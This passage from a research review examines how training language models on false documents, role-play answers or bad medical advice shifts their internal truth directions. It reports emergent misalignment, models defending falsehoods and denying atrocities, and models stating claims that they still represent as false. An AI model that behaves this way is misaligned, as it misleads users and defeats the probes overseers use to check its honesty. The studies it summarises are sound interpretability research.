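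These scores are not coherent probabilities. Before training, the smaller model's scores averaged 0.82 for the consequences of the dwarf planet and 0.38 for their negations, which add up to 1.2. Unlike the method of Burns and colleagues, the mean-difference method does not require the two scores to add up to 1.

Statements whose scores started near 0 or 1 tended to change most. The post interprets this as evidence that confident beliefs are not stable. Part of the pattern comes from the scale itself, since a score near 1 can fall a long way but can rise only slightly. However, the unrelated control statements showed no such trend.

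A commenter on the post suggested measuring Wen and colleagues' coherence score in models before and after training on false documents. The author thought the score might fall. But if the false documents were consistent with one another, the score could stay high even as the model became less accurate.

### When the direction rotates

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) compared the truth directions of models before and after several kinds of training. They taught Llama 3.3 to speak as historical figures who held beliefs now known to be false. Darwin, for example, would have accepted that a substance called the luminiferous aether carries light.

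One method trained the model on 300 answers written in character. A more intensive one, open character training, also taught it to prefer answers in character and to describe itself as the character. A third set of models trained on bad medical advice. Such training can make a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment.

| Training | Similarity of old and new truth directions (cosine) | Shift of false claims towards the true side | False claims defended when challenged |
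|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | 0.82 and 0.97 in two reports | 0.05 | 14% |
| Open character training | 0.40 | 0.12 | 62% |
| Bad medical advice | 0.58 | 0.28 | 56% |

For the historical figures, the false claims were ones each figure would have believed. For the models trained on bad advice, the shift column covers only claims that deny atrocities or praise those responsible, while the defence rate covers a wider range of false claims. The shift is measured on a scale where 0 is the average score of false statements and 1 is the average score of true ones.

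Because the direction had rotated, Sturgeon and colleagues fitted a new probe to each retrained model, so the shifts do not come from an outdated probe. But setting the averages to 0 and 1 in every model hides any change in the distance between them. The experiment can therefore show that certain claims moved relative to other statements, but not whether true and false statements became harder to separate overall.

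Before training, plausible falsehoods already scored well above the average false statement. Beliefs from the character's era scored 0.43 after the model was trained on answers in character, but training had added only 0.05, so they must have scored about 0.38 beforehand. A researcher who tested only the retrained model might attribute the whole score to the false training.

Sturgeon and colleagues also checked whether the probe detected what a character would say instead of what is true. The direction they found for claims the character would endorse was almost perpendicular to the truth direction, with a cosine of −0.003. This makes the character's views an unlikely explanation for the results, though the probe could still have detected some other property besides truth.

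### Stating a falsehood that still scores as false

Training a model on a false claim sometimes changes what the model says, while a truth probe still classifies the claim as false. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) found in *Knowingly Wrong* that this mismatch goes along with emergent misalignment, even when the false training text contains nothing harmful.

They chose 12 facts that the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 clearly represented as true and trained a separate copy to contradict each one. One copy learned to answer as if Britain had voted to remain in the European Union in 2016. Every copy stated its false fact on questions outside the training set, so the researchers used a truth probe to measure how strongly the true version still outranked it:

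surviving margin = [average score of true statements − average score of false statements] / standard deviation of scores on unrelated prompts

A positive margin means the true version still scores higher. Across the facts, models with larger margins gave more misaligned answers to unrelated questions, with a correlation of 0.96 on one set of questions and 0.77 on another. The Pluto fact produced more misalignment than its margin would predict, and according to one passage of the paper, the 0.96 correlation excludes it.

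With so few facts, these correlations are imprecise. For 12 points, a measured correlation of 0.77 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.35 to 0.93. The facts also differ in subject and in how much text the original corpus contained about them, so the surviving margin may not cause the misalignment.

A second set of models provides better evidence. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues produced the training answers for the first set by instructing a model to answer incorrectly and never admit it. For the second set, they described a world in which the false fact was true and told the model that it knew this. They removed both kinds of instruction before training.

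On 11 of the 12 facts, the models trained on the coherent world gave fewer misaligned answers. In most of these models the margin was below zero, meaning the false version had overtaken the true one. This fits the idea that misalignment comes from stating something the model still represents as false. But the first set of answers may also have carried traces of the instruction to be wrong, and a simple word-count classifier could tell the two sets apart.

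These single-fact experiments measured whether a fact had moved along the truth direction. The margin alone can't show whether the direction itself had weakened, since either change could bring the margin close to zero. The paper reports general exam scores for two of the facts. Those scores stayed within about one point of the original model's, but an exam doesn't measure how well a probe separates true statements from false ones.

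Another experiment in the paper comes closer to testing the direction. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues trained models on wrong answers throughout mathematics, trivia, cooking or sports rules, at five levels of wrongness. In mathematics, the share of misaligned answers rose from 4% at the mildest level to over 60% at the most extreme.

They then applied a probe to questions from the same subject that the model had not trained on. As the training answers became more wrong, the probe became worse at distinguishing answers of that kind from correct ones. Yet the same models still gave the correct answer a higher probability when choosing from a list. In the single-fact models, by contrast, the probe often still favoured the truth after the models' answers had changed.

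### Varying the share of false text

These studies varied the type of falsehood more than its share of the training text. *Believe It or Not* varied the number of false documents from 500 to 40,000, but in those tests it measured the model's answers about the planted claim, not how well a probe separated unrelated true and false statements. The LessWrong post compared false documents with other text instead of mixing the two in different proportions. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues varied how wrong the answers were, but every answer in their false datasets was wrong to some degree.

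Ravfogel and colleagues came closer to the missing experiment by training small models on artificial corpora. A truth direction formed even when half of the examples were unreliable. But the models learned from scratch and the errors were random, so the results don't show how much coherent falsehood would weaken a truth direction that a large model has already formed.
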